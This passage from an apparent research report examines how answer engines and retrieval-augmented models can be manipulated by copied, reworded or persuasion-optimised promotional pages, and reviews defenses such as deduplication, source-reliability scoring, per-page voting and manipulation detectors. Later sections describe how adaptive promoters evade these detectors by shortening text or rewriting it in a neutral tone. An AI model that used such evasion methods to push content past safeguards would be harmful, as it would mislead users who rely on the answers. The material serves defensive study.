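The strongest models can make this adjustment when told how the sources are related. Shao and colleagues gave four models a yes-or-no question with two sources and three reports from each source. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how closely the errors within a source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the correct answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave correlated reports too much weight. When a source's three reports were bound to agree, it counted them as 2.9 independent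 reports instead of one.

Telling a model to count each source once is risky. In one version of the test, reports from the same source had independent errors, as three customers' reviews of a pump on the same website might. Opus and Sol followed the instruction, discarded useful evidence, and gave answers that were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. The instruction helped Haiku only when errors in reports from the same source were highly correlated.

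Web pages don't state whether they draw on the same original source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had already passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33%), the pages cited for the main claim did not trace back to at least two independent origins. Another 32 answers ignored a conflict between their sources. Checking that each citation supports its sentence would catch neither problem.

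What a model learned in training may also not be independent of the pages the engine retrieves. If the model learned about the award from the pump maker's pages, retrieving those same pages will seem to confirm it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already treat as plausible. Removing duplicates from the search results can't correct for this.

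### Collapsing copies and coordinated accounts

The most direct defense is to group pages with a common origin and show the model one page from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this on a sample of 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. They used MinHash, the method dataset builders use for deduplication. It found 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the copies that a language model had reworded.

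To catch rewrites, they compared the names, numbers and quotations in two similar reports:

novelty = items that appear only in the later report / all items in the later report

They treated the later report as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. For example, if eight of an article's ten names and figures come from the pump maker's press release, its novelty is 0.2. This test caught 81–91% of rewrites by three language models and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

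Metales and colleagues then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, used both methods to keep one report per group, and asked two models which claims to accept.

| Measure | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, all reports shown | 57–67% | 56–62% |
| One report per group, copied claims | 9% | 7% |
| One report per group, reworded claims | 14% | 9% |
| One report per group, reworded with invented details | 34% | 25% |
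| Loss of accepted true claims | 2.4 points | 10 points |

Counting groups without a model's judgment worked much worse. In a related simulation, a rule that accepted any claim backed by two separate groups accepted 57% of copied lies and only 50% of true claims. A copied lie gets through when the software misses even one copy and counts it as a second source. With ten copies and a 92% detection rate, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, so a promoter can improve the odds by publishing more copies. Neither approach helps against sources that agree on a false claim without copying each other.

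Paid placement networks reuse some articles and write others from scratch. Tang and colleagues, who traced such a network in China, recommend that answer engines merge near-identical titles and copies on different sites before writing an answer. Only 14% of the placements whose titles they compared had a near-identical title on another account, so this step alone would miss most of them. They therefore also recommend weighing the history of the account behind a page, using the same signs of coordination they used to find the network.

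These signs stayed useful when the network changed its article formats, but Tang and colleagues did not test the recommendations in an answer engine. The hosting platform can also examine account histories more easily than an outside search company can.

A developer can also train a model to cite independent sources. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to grade answers in steps, including whether the cited pages have independent origins and whether the answer handles conflicts properly. They then used its grades to train a second model that writes answers. Before this training, 69% of the second model's answers to 512 questions failed at or before the independence step, compared with 38% afterward. More than half of the failures before training occurred at the first step, which checks for a valid citation.

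Most of that gain came from better citation. Among answers that reached the independence step, the failure rate fell only from 43% to 35%. Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable, because for some questions all the retrieved support came from one origin.

### Scoring sources by their reliability

Independent sources can still differ in quality. Search engines have traditionally judged quality from links, which measure popularity more than accuracy. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) instead scored websites by how often their facts were right. They used software to extract 2.8 billion facts from the web and a statistical model to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. A wrong fact can come from the page or from the extraction software, so the model estimated both kinds of error together. A manual check of a sample supported the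 results.

A source's track record on checkable facts is useful evidence, but it is a poor guide to the accuracy of its self-promotion. The pump maker has good reason to publish the right address and pump dimensions, and these would earn it a good score. It has a motive to exaggerate only when it describes its standing.

More recent systems consider reliability when selecting pages for an answer. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes two from 2025 that rely on estimates of a source's trustworthiness and consistency. If agreement between pages raises these estimates, an engine would first have to count copies of the same text as one page, or reprints would raise each other's estimates.

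*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) assigns a reliability value to each type of source by hand. Its evidence is thin. The test used 120 documents and ten queries, and the method did worse than ordinary ranking on two of the queries. The planted documents were also labeled as unreliable types of source, so the method was bound to demote some of them. A real promotional placement would look like a trade magazine article and receive the magazine's reliability value.

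### Answering from each page separately

Another group of methods limits how much any one page can influence the answer. The model answers the question from each page alone, and the system then combines the answers, as in RobustRAG (2024). *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustRAG's robustness as certifiable, meaning that it is mathematically guaranteed as long as the attacker controls few enough pages.

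Counting votes across pages works best for questions with one right answer. If a promoter wrote three of ten pages and the other seven give the correct founding date, the promoter loses by seven votes to three. Recommendations are different because honest reviewers disagree. Suppose the seven independent pages split their votes between five pump makers, and none gets more than two. The promoter's three pages then win. Combining the promoter's pages into a single vote before counting would fix this, so both defenses are needed.

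### Detecting manipulated text

Li and colleagues point out that most earlier defenses look for false statements or hidden commands, while pages rewritten for answer engines may contain neither. For each query, they rewrote one of ten candidate pages with one of seven optimization methods. Their system, GEO Defender, then processes the pages in two stages. First, a small ranking model, trained to put ordinary pages above rewritten ones, picks the top five. Then the answering model receives written rules about which sources to rely on. Another model derived these rules from earlier successes and failures.

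The system reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source from 50.3% to 6.2% across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With a filter for unnatural text, the share was 50.0%, and with a general warning it was 47.0%. The system needed only 36 training examples, and four of the seven methods in the test did not appear in them.

However, the rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals. GEO Defender therefore penalizes optimization, and would demote a pump maker that had hired a consultant, whether or not the company was honest. If answers use at least two of the ten candidates, an average page appears in at least 20% of them. A rate of 6.2% suggests that the system does more than cancel an unfair advantage.

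*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) screens for persuasion instead. A language model scores each product listing or page from 0 to 1 on each of five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. The system moves a text to the bottom of the ranking if any one score is high enough. Two simpler filters check for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance.

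The system caught 89.6% of texts written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On informational web pages, which are closer to what answer engines usually read, it caught only 50% and 77%. TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's affiliations, already uses it.

By design, the persuasion score doesn't measure whether a claim is true. Yu and colleagues told the scoring model that a single certification is normal and should score low, so a false award mentioned in one plainly worded sentence would probably pass. The system caught every text with piled-up endorsements or fake popularity, but only 2–3% of rewrites that added a confident tone or made-up statistics.

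Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. If 100 of 10,000 listings are manipulated, a system with these rates would flag about 93 of them and 119 honest ones. Yu and colleagues therefore record the reason for each flag so that a seller can appeal.

### Promoters who know the defense

A defense that stops new attack methods may still fail against someone who knows the defense and optimizes against it, which *TriShieldRAG* (2026) calls an adaptive attacker. Even a minimal adaptive attacker made the paper's three-layer system perform considerably worse than it had against fixed attacks.

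The other evidence is partial but supports the same conclusion. Invented details more than doubled the share of reworded lies that got past copy detection. Yu and colleagues leave a full adaptive test to future work, but they did test attacks shortened to the length of an honest listing. These reached the top three in 17.5–19% of cases, compared with 51% at full length, and the defense barely lowered that rate, to 15–19%. In the *E-GEO* experiments, boastful listings also escaped detection after a model rewrote them in a neutral tone.

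Making a text shorter or more sober to evade a defense also makes it less persuasive, but a promoter can rewrite its own text as often as it likes. Changing what a university publishes about its partners is much harder, so a defense that relies on the university's own account is harder to evade.

### Lateral reading by agents

Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers left a site to see what others said about it, a practice called lateral reading. An AI agent with a search tool could do the same. *ReadProbe* (2023) was an early demonstration of a language model supporting lateral reading. The largest test so far was DRAGUN, held in 2025 at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes the test.

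For each of 30 news articles, three assessors separately researched the publisher, the author and the main claims on the open web. One of them then merged the results into at most ten questions with short answers and rated each question's importance. For an article in The Verge about a lawsuit against Apple, an essential question was "What is The Verge?" Eight teams submitted systems that wrote 250-word reports on whether the articles could be trusted, citing documents from a fixed collection of 11 million web documents.

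The assessors compared every report with every expected answer. Reports fully covered the answer in 5.0% of cases, partly covered it in 7.8%, contradicted it in 0.8% and didn't address it in the remaining 86.4%. Part of the shortfall comes from the word limit and from answers missing from the collection. But the best material from all the reports combined covered far more than any single report, so individual systems missed a lot that was available.

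*From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) describes how one team added trust scores for web domains to its ranking. This brought up more trustworthy sources, but the reports matched the assessors' questions and answers only moderately well. Finding reputable pages is a different task from deciding what to ask. DRAGUN also covers only news, so it doesn't show how well an agent can confirm a partnership or an accreditation.

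### Checking one claimed partnership

Suppose the pump maker's website says that it is "a research partner of" a well-known university. An agent could check this in five steps:

1. Turn the claim into questions that someone else can answer. Does the university confirm a relationship, what kind is it, and is it current?
2. Find the university's official website through a search or a public register. A link on the pump maker's page could lead to a lookalike site.
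3. Search that website for the company's name, and read what the university says about the relationship. A page that only reprints the company's press release doesn't count as confirmation.
4. Look for records that neither party wrote as publicity, such as a funder's list of grants or a research paper with authors from both.
5. Report the relationship in the words of the best source. "The university lists the company as a sponsor of one project in 2024" is more useful than "partner".

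The university has interests too, and may want to please a sponsor. But it knows whether the partnership exists and would gain little by lying about it.

If the agent finds nothing, the claim becomes less likely but is not disproved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of such claims are true, and that universities list 70% of their real partners but also 2% of companies that are not partners. Finding the company on the university's site raises the probability from 60% to about 98%. Not finding it lowers the probability to about 31%, so an answer should call the partnership unconfirmed rather than false.

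Each check takes several searches, and a question about the best pumps could involve dozens of claims. The agent can save most of this effort by checking only the claims that would change its recommendation.

### A rule for each type of claim

An answer engine could treat a claim according to who can settle it. It would accept an organization's own page for facts the organization controls, but require confirmation from another source for claims about the organization's standing.

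| Claim | Accept the organization's own page? | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Address, opening hours, current prices | Yes | Usually unnecessary |
| Product specifications | Yes, with attribution | An independent test, if the choice depends on it |
| Number of staff or customers | Only with attribution | Audited accounts or an official register |
| Partnership | No | The named partner |
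| Award or accreditation | No | The grantor's list, and evidence that others recognize the grantor |
| "Leading" or "trusted" | No | Independent figures for a stated measure |

The rule requires one authoritative source rather than a minimum number of sources. In the simulation, requiring two separate groups of reports rejected half of all true claims, and a promoter can easily produce two groups. The grantor's list alone is enough to confirm or refute an award claim.

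An engine could still mention an organization's unconfirmed claim about its own standing, attributed to the organization, but would give the claim no weight when choosing what to recommend. If engines followed this rule, companies would gain nothing from unsupported boasts and would have less reason to publish them. The rule is only a proposal, and it would require engines to tell the types of claim apart reliably. An engine could also still accept a false specification if it didn't look for a test of it.

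### Whether reputation weights shut out newcomers

The main objection to weighting sources by reputation is that it favors organizations that are already well known. A new pump maker may have an excellent product but no press coverage, few links and no rating. If answer engines recommend only companies that others have written about, those companies gain more customers and coverage, and the newcomer falls further behind. Models already favor well-known brands, as the experiment with famous and invented skincare brands showed.

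Ratings can also carry the biases of whoever makes them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes Media Bias/Fact Check, a widely used rating of news outlets, as contested and centered on the English-speaking world. Even among the 30 published news articles used in DRAGUN, four came from outlets without an established bias rating. Most small manufacturers would have no rating of any kind.

Rules that demand several sources do the most damage because they tend to reject true claims that have only one. In the simulation by Metales and colleagues, the two-group rule accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had only one source, but 22% when four-fifths did. Most of a newcomer's true claims will have only one source.

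The objection is much weaker against the other defenses. In the same simulation, showing phi4 one report per group reduced the share of true claims it accepted by at most 2.6 percentage points, even when four-fifths of those claims had a single source. Collapsing copies can even help newcomers, because it removes an advantage that a competitor with a large publicity budget can buy.

Scoring a source by its accuracy instead of its fame would also help, though not completely. A small website offers few facts to check. A simple estimate of its accuracy is

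(correct facts + 1) / (checked facts + 2)

A site with three facts, all correct, scores 80%, while one with 300 correct facts scores 99.7%. The smaller site scores lower only because there is less evidence about it. An engine could allow for this by treating a lack of evidence as neutral, as Google tells its raters to do with small businesses.

Weighting sources by type of claim goes further because the model judges claims instead of organizations. The newcomer's prices and specifications count as much as a famous rival's, and its certificate is as easy to find in the issuer's register. When someone asks for a pump that fits a narrow shaft and costs less than $300, these facts should matter more than reputation. In the experiments on source preference, adding a suitable price to both products likewise made models rely less on a famous shop's name.

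Newcomers remain at some disadvantage, because a large company's partners are more likely to list it and a journalist is more likely to have checked its claims. A newcomer with a real but unlisted partnership would get no credit for it until the partner published a confirmation, though the newcomer can ask for one. If engines accepted such claims without confirmation, the newcomer would have to compete with every company willing to invent a partner.
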